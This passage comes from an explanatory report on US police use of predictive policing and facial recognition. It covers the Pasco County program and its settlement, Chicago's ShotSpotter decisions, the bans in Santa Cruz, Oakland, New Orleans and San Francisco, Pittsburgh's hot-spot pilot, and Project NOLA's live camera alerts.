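Deputies then went to the homes of people on the list, often many times. McGrory and Bedi counted more than 12,500 of these checks from September 2015 onward. The program targeted almost 1,000 people in five years, and at least one in ten was under 18. Deputies looked for 15-year-old Rio Wojtecki at least 21 times in about four months, although his only charges came from stealing motorized bicycles with a friend and he already had a probation officer. They fined another teenager's mother $2,500 for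 keeping five chickens in her backyard.

Royce Rodgers, a former corporal, said that deputies measured the grass outside the homes of people who would not cooperate, to find a violation. At one house they saw a 17-year-old smoking a cigarette, but the father of the boy they had come for refused to send the teenagers out. "We couldn't get the kids," Rodgers recalled. "So we arrested the dad." The charges were later dropped. Rodgers was suing the sheriff's office at the time, but documents from a later case support this account of the program's purpose, including an email in which a deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison."

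The sheriff's office said that objective data reduced bias, and the Times found no sign that the program disproportionately targeted people by race. Three of the 21 families the Times interviewed did not mind the visits. The office also said that burglaries and thefts had fallen since 2011, but property crime had fallen by a similar amount in the seven largest nearby police jurisdictions, and violent crime had risen only in Pasco.

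The investigation won a Pulitzer Prize but did not end the program, as the title of WUSF's *After Making Few Changes, Pasco Sheriff Continues Controversial Policing Tactics* (2021) indicates. The US Justice Department, which was funding a separate list of adults with repeated arrests for violence or drugs, responded to the investigation more quickly by ordering work on that list to stop and commissioning a review. *An Assessment of the Pasco County Sheriff's Office's Focused Deterrence Strategy* (Taniguchi and Hoogesteyn, 2022) found no evidence that being on that list led to more stops or arrests. It did not examine the older list that the Times had written about, which did not depend on the federal grant.

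### The lawsuit and what the sheriff conceded

The Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm, sued Nocco in federal court in March 2021 on behalf of Dalanea Taylor, whom the office had labeled a prolific offender, and three parents of people with that label. The plaintiffs argued that the visits violated the Fourth Amendment because deputies went beyond the permission any stranger has to knock on a front door. They also said deputies had interfered with family life and imposed something like probation without notice or a hearing.

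Mediation failed in April 2022, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*. The checks fell from 229 in 2021 to two in 2022. The plaintiffs noted that the steepest drop came after they sued, while Nocco attributed the decline to a staff shortage and a new focus on fentanyl. In January 2023 the office started a program for "focused offenders", which used no objective scoring and still allowed checks, though not random ones.

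Nocco argued that part of the case was moot because the old program was over. The judge disagreed. The *Order* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida called the cancellation "a readily changeable executive policy", meaning that the sheriff could reverse it at will. The judge ruled against the plaintiffs on other points, finding nothing unconstitutional in the written policies themselves, and left it to a trial to decide whether deputies had broken the law in carrying them out.

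The two sides settled in December 2024, just before that trial. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) states that some checks, including visits at night, exceeded the permission to knock. It also states that checks interfered with the plaintiffs' liberty and "directly and substantially" interfered with their family relationships. Nocco promised not to return to a substantially similar system of listing people and visiting them repeatedly without suspicion, and the court kept the power to enforce the deal. The plaintiffs received $105,000 and paid their own legal fees.

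In the agreement, the sheriff concedes most of the facts behind a finding that the program violated the Constitution, but "denies liability". Wilson (2024), writing for the Institute for Justice in *Case Closed*, therefore goes a little too far in calling this an admission of a constitutional violation. Nocco's office called settling "strictly a financial decision" and said a trial could have cost millions, according to FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*.

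### Evaluation and litigation compared

Both routes were slow. Chicago shut down its program a little over three years after RAND published its results. The Pasco case took three years and nine months, although the visits had nearly ended by the case's second year.

The evaluation cost Chicago little because a federal grant paid for it, but the department was free to ignore the results. The lawsuit required years of legal work. Outside groups also needed a separate case to get documents about the program. Southern Legal Counsel reported that a Florida appeals court ruled that the sheriff had broken public records law by withholding them. A sheriffs' insurance fund covered the $105,000 payment, which equaled about two weeks of the intelligence section's budget. If Nocco's explanation is accurate, the office worried much more about the cost of a trial than about the damages.

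The plaintiffs got a promise that a judge can enforce, which nobody has in Chicago, but it is narrow. The agreement does not mention the "focused offenders" program, so deputies may still be able to single people out as long as they avoid the old process and its repeated visits without suspicion.

### ShotSpotter and the mayor's promise

Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter, SoundThinking's gunshot sensors, because voters elected a mayor who had promised to end the contract. Brandon Johnson's campaign said the technology had played a "pivotal role" in the 2021 police killing of 13-year-old Adam Toledo (OPB, *Chicago will drop controversial ShotSpotter gunfire detection system Portland considered*, 2024). As mayor, Johnson declined to renew the contract, and regular alerts stopped in September 2024. The police superintendent and two-thirds of the city council had opposed the decision (Hecke,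 *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'*, 2026). The council tried to get around the mayor by empowering the superintendent to sign a contract, but the system stayed off (Chicago Sun-Times, *Council turns up heat to find replacement for ShotSpotter*, 2026). In May 2026 a University of Chicago analysis found that crime and police response times had not increased after the cancellation (McDevitt, *Mayor says UChicago ShotSpotter study affirms contract cancellation was right call*, 2026). Pressure to replace the system continued. In October Johnson, who was running for reelection, announced a test of a new system in six police districts (WTTW News, *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System*, 2026). In November voters overwhelmingly backed a referendum on resuming gunshot detection (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot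 detection technology*). Two weeks later the council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days, until December 18, 2026, to award a replacement contract or explain the delay (Lum, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026).

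## Santa Cruz and Oakland: the first laws against predictive policing

In Los Angeles and Chicago, a later police chief could bring predictive policing back without repealing any law. Santa Cruz, California, took that option away from its own chiefs in 2020 by passing the first American ban on the practice, and Oakland passed its own ban in January 2021. The Santa Cruz law confirmed a decision the police had made three years earlier. Oakland's ban is part of a much larger system for controlling what police buy, and that system has a mixed record.

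### From pilot to ban in Santa Cruz

Santa Cruz police began piloting predictive policing in 2011, and PredPol based itself in the city the next year. The department used the company's software until 2017, when Andy Mills became chief and imposed a moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing*. Mills thought the forecasts could have been useful if officers had worked with residents on the underlying problems. Instead, the department used them "to do purely enforcement", which led to conflict.

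Justin Cummings, Santa Cruz's first Black mayor, proposed the law after joining an ACLU panel on surveillance, according to the campaign group Oakland Privacy. The council approved it 7-0 on June 23, 2020, four weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. Final adoption was due on August 11 (Ibarra, 2020, *Santa Cruz becomes first U.S. city to approve ban on predictive policing*). Mills backed a ban "until such time that it can be peer reviewed and scientifically proven" (KQED, *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?*), and PredPol also supported the law.

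An earlier draft, approved by a council committee, would also have required public debate and a use policy for every surveillance technology, according to the ACLU of Northern California, which campaigned for it. The final law contains only the bans on predictive policing and face recognition. It does not cover license plate readers, and Santa Cruz had a contract for them with Flock until January 2026.

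### What the Santa Cruz law covers

The city's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2020) bars all city departments from obtaining, keeping or using predictive policing technology, which it defines as software that predicts "information or trends about crime or criminality", whether past or future. The definition covers both place-based and person-based prediction, including forecasts of who might become a victim. Read literally, it also covers a spreadsheet that projects next month's burglaries from last year's, because the law has no exception for ordinary crime analysis.

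Santa Cruz police do not break the law by receiving information they did not request, such as a forecast from another agency, provided they log it and the city publishes the log.

The council can lift the ban by passing a resolution. It must first find that the technology "meets scientifically validated and peer reviewed research", protects everyone's civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. The council makes this finding itself, and no outside expert has to agree, so the ban is weaker than the "ironclad" one that Matt Cagle, an ACLU attorney, described. PredPol's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that the company's software already met the conditions, and a sympathetic council could have cited the founders' Los Angeles trial, which a peer-reviewed journal had published.

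Still, the law went beyond the chief's moratorium by requiring a new chief who wanted prediction software to persuade the council in public, and by letting residents ask a court to enforce the ban. Anyone planning to sue must first give the city 90 days to correct the violation, and the ordinance does not provide for damages.

### How Oakland's ordinance works

Oakland's law grew out of a dispute over surveillance cameras. In 2013 the city planned to extend a federally funded surveillance network from its port and airport to the streets, with more than 700 cameras, some in schools. After protests, the council confined the network to the port and airport, and in January 2016 it created a nine-member Privacy Advisory Commission, according to The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021). Police had been using devices that imitate cellphone towers to locate phones since 2006. At the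 commission's second meeting, a deputy police chief publicly described how the department used them, which it had never done before.

The council adopted a surveillance oversight ordinance in May 2018. The version in Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) works as follows:

1. Before seeking a grant or a vendor's proposal for a new technology, city staff notify the chair of the privacy commission, which discusses the plan at its next meeting.
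2. Staff write an impact report. It explains how the technology works, where police would use it, what it costs, how it could harm civil liberties, what alternatives staff considered and how it has performed elsewhere.
3. Staff also write a use policy, which is legally enforceable. It specifies who may use the system and for what, how long the city keeps the data, who else can see the data and how the city will check for misuse.
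4. The commission reviews both documents in public and advises the council to adopt, change or reject the policy. If it gives no advice within 90 days, staff can go to the council anyway.
5. The council votes in public. It may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil rights, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would be as effective.
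6. Staff report every year on use, data sharing, complaints, audits, costs and results. The council then reconsiders its decision, and if it withdraws approval, the city must stop using the technology.
7. Anyone can sue to enforce the ordinance or a use policy. People whom the city has surveilled in violation of the rules can recover at least $1,000, or $100 a day if that comes to more. The city pays the legal fees of plaintiffs who win.

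These rules close several loopholes that let police acquire technology without a vote. Police need the council's approval to accept a donation or a free trial of a new product. The ordinance also voids secrecy clauses in new surveillance contracts. A Lawfare review of local surveillance laws found the laws promising but urged cities to do more about secrecy clauses, which vendors use to avoid scrutiny.

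Police can skip the vote temporarily in an emergency or during an event with at least 10,000 people. A more important exception covers technology they already had when the law passed. They could keep using it until the council voted on its use policy, so delay favored the police.

### Oakland's 2021 prohibitions

In January 2021 the council voted unanimously to ban some technologies outright instead of subjecting them to this process. It widened its 2019 ban on face recognition to include software that identifies people by their voices or the way they walk. It also banned algorithms that use existing data to predict where or when crime is likely, or who is likely to be connected to it. The privacy commission had sponsored the changes, and EFF called Oakland the largest city to ban predictive policing.

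Oakland's ban is stricter than Santa Cruz's. The council can lift it only by amending the ordinance, not by finding that a product works. Staff who receive a forecast by accident must destroy it, unless the law requires them to keep it as evidence that could clear someone. The preamble says that arrest data can carry racist policing into the predictions, but it does not mention any prediction software in use in Oakland, so the ban appears to have been pre-emptive.

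The definition excludes software that only maps past crime, such as a heat map. This exemption is sensible, since police have mapped crime for decades, but it is also broad. PredPol's boxes in Los Angeles mostly stayed in the same places from day to day, so officers using a map of the past year's burglaries would probably patrol many of the same blocks. Oakland police are free to use such a map, and any bias in the crime records would affect it too.

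### Whether oversight changes what police buy

Early assessments of these ordinances were favorable. S.T.O.P.'s *New CCOPS on the Beat* counted 15 jurisdictions with oversight laws by February 2020 and found that compliance seemed to be giving the public more information and cities more control. The ACLU of Massachusetts (2019) concluded from police documents that such laws prevent secret agreements with companies like Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera business. Both groups oppose unchecked police surveillance, and the ACLU has campaigned for these laws.

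Oakland's commission had some successes. The council adopted its draft policy requiring police to get a warrant before using the phone-tracking devices. The commission also investigated a 2017 immigration raid and uncovered a little-known agreement with federal immigration authorities, which the council later ended.

License plate readers were a harder test because police already used and valued them. The department had 35 on its vehicles and credited them with helping to find missing people and homicide suspects. Brian Hofer, the commission's chair, began asking for records on them in 2019. When police produced some of the records in August 2021, they admitted they had done no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. They were also keeping data for two years, although their own policy set a six-month limit. Hofer said the records showed that the FBI had more access than the policy allowed.

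The commission had already recommended a two-year suspension that February. A council committee instead told police to hand over the missing documents. Hofer sued the city in September 2021, as an individual and as head of the nonprofit Secure Justice. His commission could only advise the council, and its members were volunteers with no lawyer or investigator. Seattle had three full-time employees working on its surveillance ordinance. Hofer told The Oaklandside that he doubted this model of oversight could work without an inspector general. The city's chief privacy officer blamed "missteps and misunderstandings" and did not think police were deliberately obstructing the commission.

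In October 2023 the council voted to deploy 300 stationary license plate readers, according to Oakland Privacy. Secure Justice sued again in November 2025, asking a court to stop Oakland from using its plate reader system. It also accused police of telling the council that only ShotSpotter could provide gunshot detection when they knew of other vendors, according to Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025). If that is true, it exposes a weakness in the procedure, because the council has to compare alternatives using information from the department that wants the product.

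Reporting has been uneven. Oakland's February *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda Packet* (2026) still included the police report on ShotSpotter for 2024. But by April the commission had the 2025 reports on ShotSpotter and three other technologies, according to its *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026).

Oakland's experience suggests that an oversight ordinance is better at exposing what police do than at stopping them. The commission uncovered serious violations and recommended a suspension, but the council did not order one. A public vote can help the police, because a system that has been through the full procedure is harder to attack as secret or unauthorized.

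### Pittsburgh's pilot

Pittsburgh had no such procedure in February 2017, when its police began piloting a prediction system with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), most residents had no chance to hear of it until the researchers published a paper in October 2018. A Carnegie Mellon web page from the deployment phase mentions coverage on NBC News, so the pilot was not a complete secret. But a task force at Pitt Cyber, a University of Pittsburgh institute, found no attempt to consult or inform the public before the system went into use.

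The pilot had better evidence behind it than PredPol did. The software divided the city into 500-foot squares and chose 36 for extra patrols each week. Half were "chronic" hot spots, based on a simple 12-month average of violent crime. The other half were "temporary" hot spots, chosen by a neural network that used crime reports and 911 calls to predict where crime might flare up.

*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) reports a test of the system. The researchers split each of the city's six police zones in half, chose at random which half would start, and alternated between the halves every week. They gave police the hot spots for the active half and withheld the other half's hot spots for comparison. Over a year, the hot spots that police knew about had roughly 71 serious violent crimes instead of 95, a drop of 25.3 percent. Foot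 patrols reduced crime, but car patrols had no detectable benefit. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hot spot patrols, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project*.

These numbers are small. If the patrols had no effect and each crime were independent of the others, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 16. The researchers' main statistical test found a significant effect, but it relied on how many patrols each hot spot received, which they had not randomized. They checked whether officers had favored quieter or busier places and found no sign of it. They had also built the system they were testing.

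The pilot ended in December 2019, when its funding ran out. In June 2020, during the protests over Floyd's death, Carnegie Mellon students formed a coalition against predictive policing and gathered about 3,600 signatures. The task force urged the city to keep the program suspended. Some members found the results compelling and others distrusted the data, but all agreed that the lack of transparency justified suspension. Mayor Bill Peduto confirmed that the program would not restart, citing the risk of racial bias, and suggested that the hot spots might need social workers instead of police, Route Fifty (2020) reported.

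Pittsburgh City Council passed a law that September. The first draft, *Select Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2020), used much of Santa Cruz's wording. PublicSource reported that the law requires council approval before the city acquires or uses predictive policing or facial recognition, although Johnson and colleagues describe it as a permanent ban. The public safety director can waive the approval requirement for up to 90 days in an emergency.

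The sponsor of Pittsburgh's bill acknowledged that the city was not using facial recognition or predictive policing, according to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pittsburgh City Council introduces police facial recognition, predictive policing ban*. But police had used a statewide system to search for a protest suspect's face, and the law did not apply to that system. Councilman Ricky Burgess voted for the bill but called it "window dressing", according to Davidson's *Mayor Peduto to sign legislation restricting facial recognition in Pittsburgh*.

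Publicity about the pilot did not last. Awareness of government algorithms in the area was still "strikingly low" years later, according to *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023).

### The bans in December 2026

Both California bans appear to be in force. A November 2025 copy of Santa Cruz's code lists no amendment to the chapter since 2020. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission is still active and reviewed the police department's 2025 report on license plate readers in June 2026, according to its *Privacy Advisory Commission Agenda* (2026). Sebastopol, another California city, has copied Oakland's definition of predictive policing into its own code.

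No court appears to have ruled on either ban, and neither city's police are known to have used a forbidden product. The lack of known violations is only modest evidence of compliance. Oakland's plate reader violations were discovered after a commissioner made requests for two years, and a forecasting feature inside a larger software package would be harder to notice. SoundThinking already supplies Oakland with ShotSpotter and also sells ResourceRouter, which the ban would probably cover.

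The bans have also faced little pressure. Police departments were already losing interest in stand-alone prediction software when Santa Cruz and Oakland outlawed it. Oakland police wanted license plate readers much more, and the city council allowed them to have hundreds.

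## New Orleans: a secret program, a ban and its repeal

The New Orleans ban took away a tool detectives were using, unlike the bans on prediction software in Santa Cruz and Oakland. The city council outlawed facial recognition searches in December 2020 and allowed them again 19 months later, when New Orleans had the highest murder rate of any U.S. city. Within months, a private camera network was sending officers live alerts that the new rules did not allow.

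### Palantir's free software

In February 2012 Mayor Mitch Landrieu signed an agreement that gave New Orleans police free use of software from Palantir, the company whose product the Los Angeles police had received through a charity. James Carville, a Democratic strategist and paid adviser to Palantir, said the project was "entirely my idea". The city treated the software as philanthropy, so the deal never went through public procurement. The council had no power over police contracts anyway. Type Investigations (2018), a newsroom that published the story with the technology site The Verge, found that six years later, leading council members had still not heard of the arrangement.

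The software did person-based prediction by tracing links between people. When an analyst entered a nickname, a phone number or part of a license plate, it searched gang and ballistics records, jail phone calls, social media and the cards officers fill in when they stop someone. Officers had completed more than 70,000 of those cards in 2011 and 2012, when their chief measured performance by the number of cards. The analyst used each person's ties to known shooters and victims to judge who was most at risk. Police started with every shooting victim between 2011 and 2013 and built a list of about 3,900 people.

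Police and social service agencies summoned some of the people on the list to meetings, where they threatened them with prosecution if they reoffended and offered training and help finding work. Of the 308 people who attended between October 2012 and March 2017, 32 found a job through the program and 50 were later in detention. Prosecutors indicted 83 alleged gang members in 16 months.

Murders fell for about two years, and Palantir cited the results when it tried to sell Chicago a similar package for $3 million, but Chicago did not buy it. Nicholas Corsaro, a criminologist who evaluated the meetings, found that homicides had fallen across the city but not by a statistically significant amount in the neighborhoods the program targeted. Corsaro had helped design the police gang database and did not know that Palantir's software was using it.

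Two weeks after the investigation appeared, Landrieu's office said it would not renew the agreement, according to Type Investigations' *New Orleans ends its Palantir predictive policing program* (2018). Publicity was the obvious trigger, but the program was also easy to end because the last extension had been due to expire about a week before the story ran, Landrieu was about to leave office, and letting the agreement lapse required no vote.

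### Police denials and the 2020 ban

Council president Jason Williams, who had not known about Palantir, worked with a local campaign group, Eye on Surveillance, on a law to control police technology. Their first draft, like Oakland's oversight ordinance, required council approval and annual reports for each new system. Williams removed those requirements at the police department's request, The Lens reported. The council also dropped a proposed ban on license plate readers.

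The draft still banned facial recognition, which city officials had assured the council they did not have. In November 2020 the police admitted that state and federal agencies had been running searches for detectives, according to The Lens' *New Orleans Police Department using facial recognition despite years of denial* (2020). The city had just said in response to a records request that the department "does not employ" the technology. A spokesman explained that "employ" had referred to ownership. The department had no written policy on the searches and could not say how many it had made. Emails later showed a formal arrangement with the Louisiana State Police dating to at least 2018, according to The Lens' *City releases dozens of pages of emails*.

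This admission meant that the ban, which the council had planned as pre-emptive, would end an existing police practice. Williams's chief of staff said the office had expected no difficulty with a ban because it believed the police did not use facial recognition. Superintendent Shaun Ferguson, who said he had not known about the searches either, asked for time to write a policy. Six of the seven council members voted for the ban anyway on December 17.

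The law covered facial recognition, predictive policing, cell-site simulators (devices that imitate phone towers) and "characteristic tracking", which searches video for people or vehicles by features such as clothing or color (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, 2020). It barred officials from using these tools or any information from them, so detectives could no longer send photographs to the state police. But the city could still use evidence from facial recognition if no official had produced it, requested it or known that someone was producing it.

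The ban on predictive policing covered forecasts about people and places, but not software that displays past crime statistics. The Lens could not establish whether the ban applied to a Motorola product and a city program for identifying high-risk residents, both of which had abilities similar to Palantir's.

### The murder rate and the repeal

The council passed the ban when murders had recently fallen to their lowest level in decades. In the first half of 2022 the city had 145 murders, while its police force was at its smallest in decades. Ferguson told reporters that "technology is needed to solve these crimes" (Dave, 2022, *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*). Virginia was replacing its own ban that summer.

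Mayor LaToya Cantrell and the NOLA Coalition, an alliance of more than a hundred businesses and civic groups, also pressed for repeal. Williams, who had become district attorney, now told the council that facial recognition "could be an amazing tool".

Cantrell's administration first proposed a much broader rollback. Its draft, introduced in February 2022, would have loosened the ban on predictive policing and allowed facial recognition for any crime as long as an outside agency ran the search. Three council members objected that the draft would let civilian departments use surveillance tools on their own employees. The sponsor, Eugene Green, withdrew it and returned with a narrower one.

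Ten national civil liberties groups urged the council to keep the ban. In EPIC's *NOLA Coalition Letter Supporting FRT Ban* (2022), they argued that surveillance technologies "do not actually decrease crime". To support this, they cited research on cameras and predictive policing, not facial recognition searches. Their claim that 92 percent of matches are false came from live scanning by police in Britain, a different use of the technology.

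Local opponents had a better argument. At the council meeting on July 21, Lesli Harris asked police sergeant David Barnes what the searches had achieved before the ban. Myers reports in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban* that Barnes did not know how often detectives had used them or what had resulted. Supporters could cite unsolved killings, but no case in which a search had helped solve one. Neither side had evidence from New Orleans because the police had not kept any.

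The council voted four to two for repeal. One member, Helena Moreno, was absent with COVID-19 symptoms.

| Technology | From December 2020 | From July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Banned | Police may request searches for listed violent crimes |
| Cell-site simulators | Banned | Police may use them |
| Predictive policing | Banned | Banned |
| Characteristic tracking | Banned | Banned |

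Under the police policy that accompanied the repeal, detectives first had to try every other way of identifying a suspect. A supervisor then checked that they had reasonable suspicion and sent the image to a state analysis center, where at least two examiners had to agree before reporting a match.

In August the council voted six to none to add limits on police use of facial recognition. Police had to report each search and its outcome to the council, and they could not use the technology to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults. The sponsors had also wanted a judge to approve every search, but they dropped that requirement after the criminal court judges said they did not know enough about the technology, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

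The new reports soon showed that the police were getting little from the searches. Ng (2023), in *‘Wholly Ineffective and Pretty Obviously Racist’*, counted 15 completed searches in nearly a year. Nine found no match, three produced a wrong one, and one led to an arrest. All but one of the requests concerned a Black suspect. Ng found no false arrests. Green was untroubled and said that solving one crime in ten years without abuse would be "a victory for the citizens of New Orleans".

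The murder wave was the main argument for allowing searches under these rules, but fifteen searches could not have done much about it. Fifteen is also too few to measure the software's accuracy.

### What made the ban fragile

Adam Schwartz, a lawyer at EFF, called the repeal part of a "pendulum swing" between fear of surveillance and fear of crime (Metz, *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure*). The timing supports this view. The council passed the ban in the year of the George Floyd protests, when crime was low, and undid most of its practical effect during the next surge in murders.

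The council had changed as well as the crime rate. Of the four members who voted for repeal, only Joe Giarrusso had served in 2020. If one of the four had switched sides, the vote would have been a tie. The ban on predictive policing also stayed in place through the rise in murders, even though Ferguson had said the department would like to use all four technologies. Green apparently dropped the repeal of that ban to get the rest of the proposal passed.

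The murder wave contributed to the ban's repeal, but the council did not restore the ban even though violent crime in New Orleans had fallen to historic lows by 2025. JP Morrell, who had voted against repeal, told Ng in 2023 that he would not propose a new ban without the votes to pass it.

### Project NOLA's live alerts

While detectives were sending the state a photograph or two a month, other officers were getting live facial recognition matches on their phones. The matches came from Project NOLA, a nonprofit that Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded in 2009. It has access to about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and other private buildings. An $87,000 bequest helped Lagarde buy cameras that can recognize a face from about 700 feet away, and roughly 200 of the network's cameras, mostly in and around the French Quarter, now have this ability. The city does not pay Project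 NOLA and has no contract with it.

The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (May 2025) revealed how the alerts worked. Lagarde kept the watchlist, and officers could ask for help finding someone but could not edit the list. Each likely match sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones. Officers then looked the person up and tried to make an arrest.

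The system could also search the past 30 days of video. In one case, a detective gave Lagarde images of a man who had snatched a cellphone. Lagarde searched for the man's clothing, found footage with a clearer view of his face and used facial recognition to get a possible name. The detective checked the match, as good practice requires, by comparing the suspect's appearance and tattoos with photographs on social media, and then obtained a warrant. Lagarde added the man to the watchlist, and a few days later the cameras detected him. The police report did not mention facial recognition.

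On Facebook, Project NOLA credited the cameras with a role in at least 34 arrests from early 2023. The Post found dozens of arrests, including those of at least four people who faced only nonviolent charges. Over about the same period, the official procedure led to one arrest. These numbers help explain why officers liked the alerts, but nobody outside the network can check them. The city kept no count, Lagarde published only some of the cases, and Barnes said that Lagarde's posts sometimes overstated the technology's role. There is also no record of how often the alerts pointed to the wrong person.

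None of these arrests appeared in the police's required reports to the council, so council members were judging facial recognition from records that left out most of the arrests it had contributed to.

### Whether a private tip is police surveillance

Williams, the district attorney, defended the alerts by comparing Lagarde to a resident who looks out of a window and reports a crime. The comparison works for an unsolicited tip but not for the cellphone case, where a detective asked for help and supplied the pictures. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, called the arrangement a "shell game" that could let police avoid the legal limits on tracking people, according to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025).

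The council had already lifted the ban when the alerts documented by the Post began, so the alerts bypassed the 2022 rules. Those rules required officers to send each image to the state center and prohibited using facial recognition as a general "surveillance tool". The original ban would probably have covered the alerts too, since the police knew about them and often asked for help, but it might not have stopped them. Before 2020 the police had obtained searches from outside agencies without telling the council, and both laws depended heavily on the department to disclose what its officers were doing.

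### The pause and the failed ordinance

Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick stopped the automated alerts in April 2025. A captain had raised concerns during an internal review, and the Post had been requesting records since February. The cameras stayed on, and Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts and could pass on a suspect's location by phone, text or email. State police and federal agencies also continued to receive matches.

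Kirkpatrick wanted police to resume using the technology legally. She asked the council to allow live alerts, citing the January 1 attack that killed 14 people on Bourbon Street and the escape of ten inmates from the city jail in May, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. Project NOLA's cameras had helped track one of the escapees. An independent review after the Bourbon Street attack, overseen by former Los Angeles police chief Bratton, suggested drones and threat-prediction systems but did not recommend facial recognition.

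Green and another council member, Oliver Thomas, proposed an ordinance that would have let police use live facial recognition to find missing people and investigate 49 crimes, ranging from murder to purse snatching. Police could have run their own system or contracted with Project NOLA. The ordinance prohibited any use for immigration enforcement, but a new state law, Act 399, made it a felony for local officials to refuse certain federal immigration requests. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reports that Morrell concluded the city would not be able to keep its promise. The problem was preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides local rules.

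Thomas withdrew the proposal in August 2025. His mayoral campaign said it needed further study, including a review of the new state law, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Fear of federal immigration enforcement seems to have done more to stop it than the earlier concerns about accuracy and racial bias.

The withdrawal kept the city from approving live facial recognition, but it also left Project NOLA free of the reporting requirements in the proposed ordinance. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana, which opposed the proposal, told NPR that "we've defaulted to a private model". In December 2025 the network had about 250 people on its "hot lists". Lagarde chose some of them himself because he believed they were involved in serious crime. He said he still sent the police "unsolicited" tips about people he knew they wanted.

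Police solicited some of the contact. In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, Stanley (2026) describes emails that a privacy researcher obtained, in which officers sent Lagarde photographs of suspects in November 2025, seven months into the pause. Lagarde told one detective that he had reactivated her account. The department dismissed the researcher's complaint, saying that sending such requests was not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley, who works for the ACLU, argues that the practice probably continued into 2026, but the researcher had received no records from after November.

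### The position in late 2026

Project NOLA was still running its facial recognition cameras in August 2026, according to *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*, a highly critical article in the magazine Current Affairs. The 2022 rules appear to remain in force, and the council has neither authorized the live alerts nor restored the ban.

Moreno, who co-wrote the original ban, is now mayor. On August 31 her administration announced that New Orleans would not apply to a $300 million federal program that pays for police technology in exchange for cooperation on immigration enforcement. *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that the city had considered applying because it was short of money. *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026) reports that the council voted unanimously in August to require quarterly public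 reports on police drones. Neither decision affects the private cameras. Lagarde says the people who host them provide the oversight, because they can unplug a camera if they stop trusting him.

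## San Francisco and the companies that paused sales of facial recognition

San Francisco still has the facial recognition ban it passed in 2019, more than a year before New Orleans adopted one that it later repealed. But San Francisco officers have asked other agencies to run searches for them, and voters have exempted police drones from the ban. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or paused sales of the technology to police. This did little to limit the supply, because other companies already specialized in selling it to police.

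### What the 2019 ban covers

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, its city council, approved the ban on May 14, 2019, and passed an amended version by ten votes to one on June 4. Mayor London Breed let it become law without signing it. San Francisco was the first major American city to ban government use of facial recognition, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026). The ban was pre-emptive, since the city's police had stopped testing the technology in 2017, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported.

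The ordinance, published as the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), forbids city departments to obtain, keep or use facial recognition or any information that comes from it. The definition takes in any automated or partly automated process that helps identify someone by their face, so it covers both searches of a photograph and live scanning. The ban has several limits:

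- It binds only the city. Businesses, residents, and state and federal agencies can use the technology as before.
- It does not apply to federally regulated facilities at the airport and port.
- The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt their investigative work by certifying in writing that they need a particular technology.
- A department may receive a match that it did not ask for, as long as it logs the match in its annual surveillance report.

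In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors added an exception to its ban for devices with built-in, non-removable face recognition, such as a phone that unlocks when it detects its owner's face. Departments can own these devices but cannot use the feature. The same amendment narrowed the ban to face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, this might not cover a search that another agency runs on its own software. The police have interpreted the ban more broadly, telling officers in a January 2021 bulletin that information from such searches was also off limits.

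No regulator enforces the ban, and the ordinance sets no fine. People affected by a violation can ask a court to stop it, but they must first give the city 30 days to correct it, and they cannot claim damages under the ordinance. This procedure suits a continuing violation, such as a camera system that stays on, but is much weaker against a single search, which is over before anyone outside the department hears of it.

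The ban is one part of a surveillance oversight ordinance similar to Oakland's, and the police have been slow to comply with the rest. In 2023 they said they had more than 40 technologies that needed the board's approval. They now list 25 on their website but have posted regular annual reports on only three: plate readers, ShotSpotter and cameras owned by people outside city government.

### Searches by other agencies

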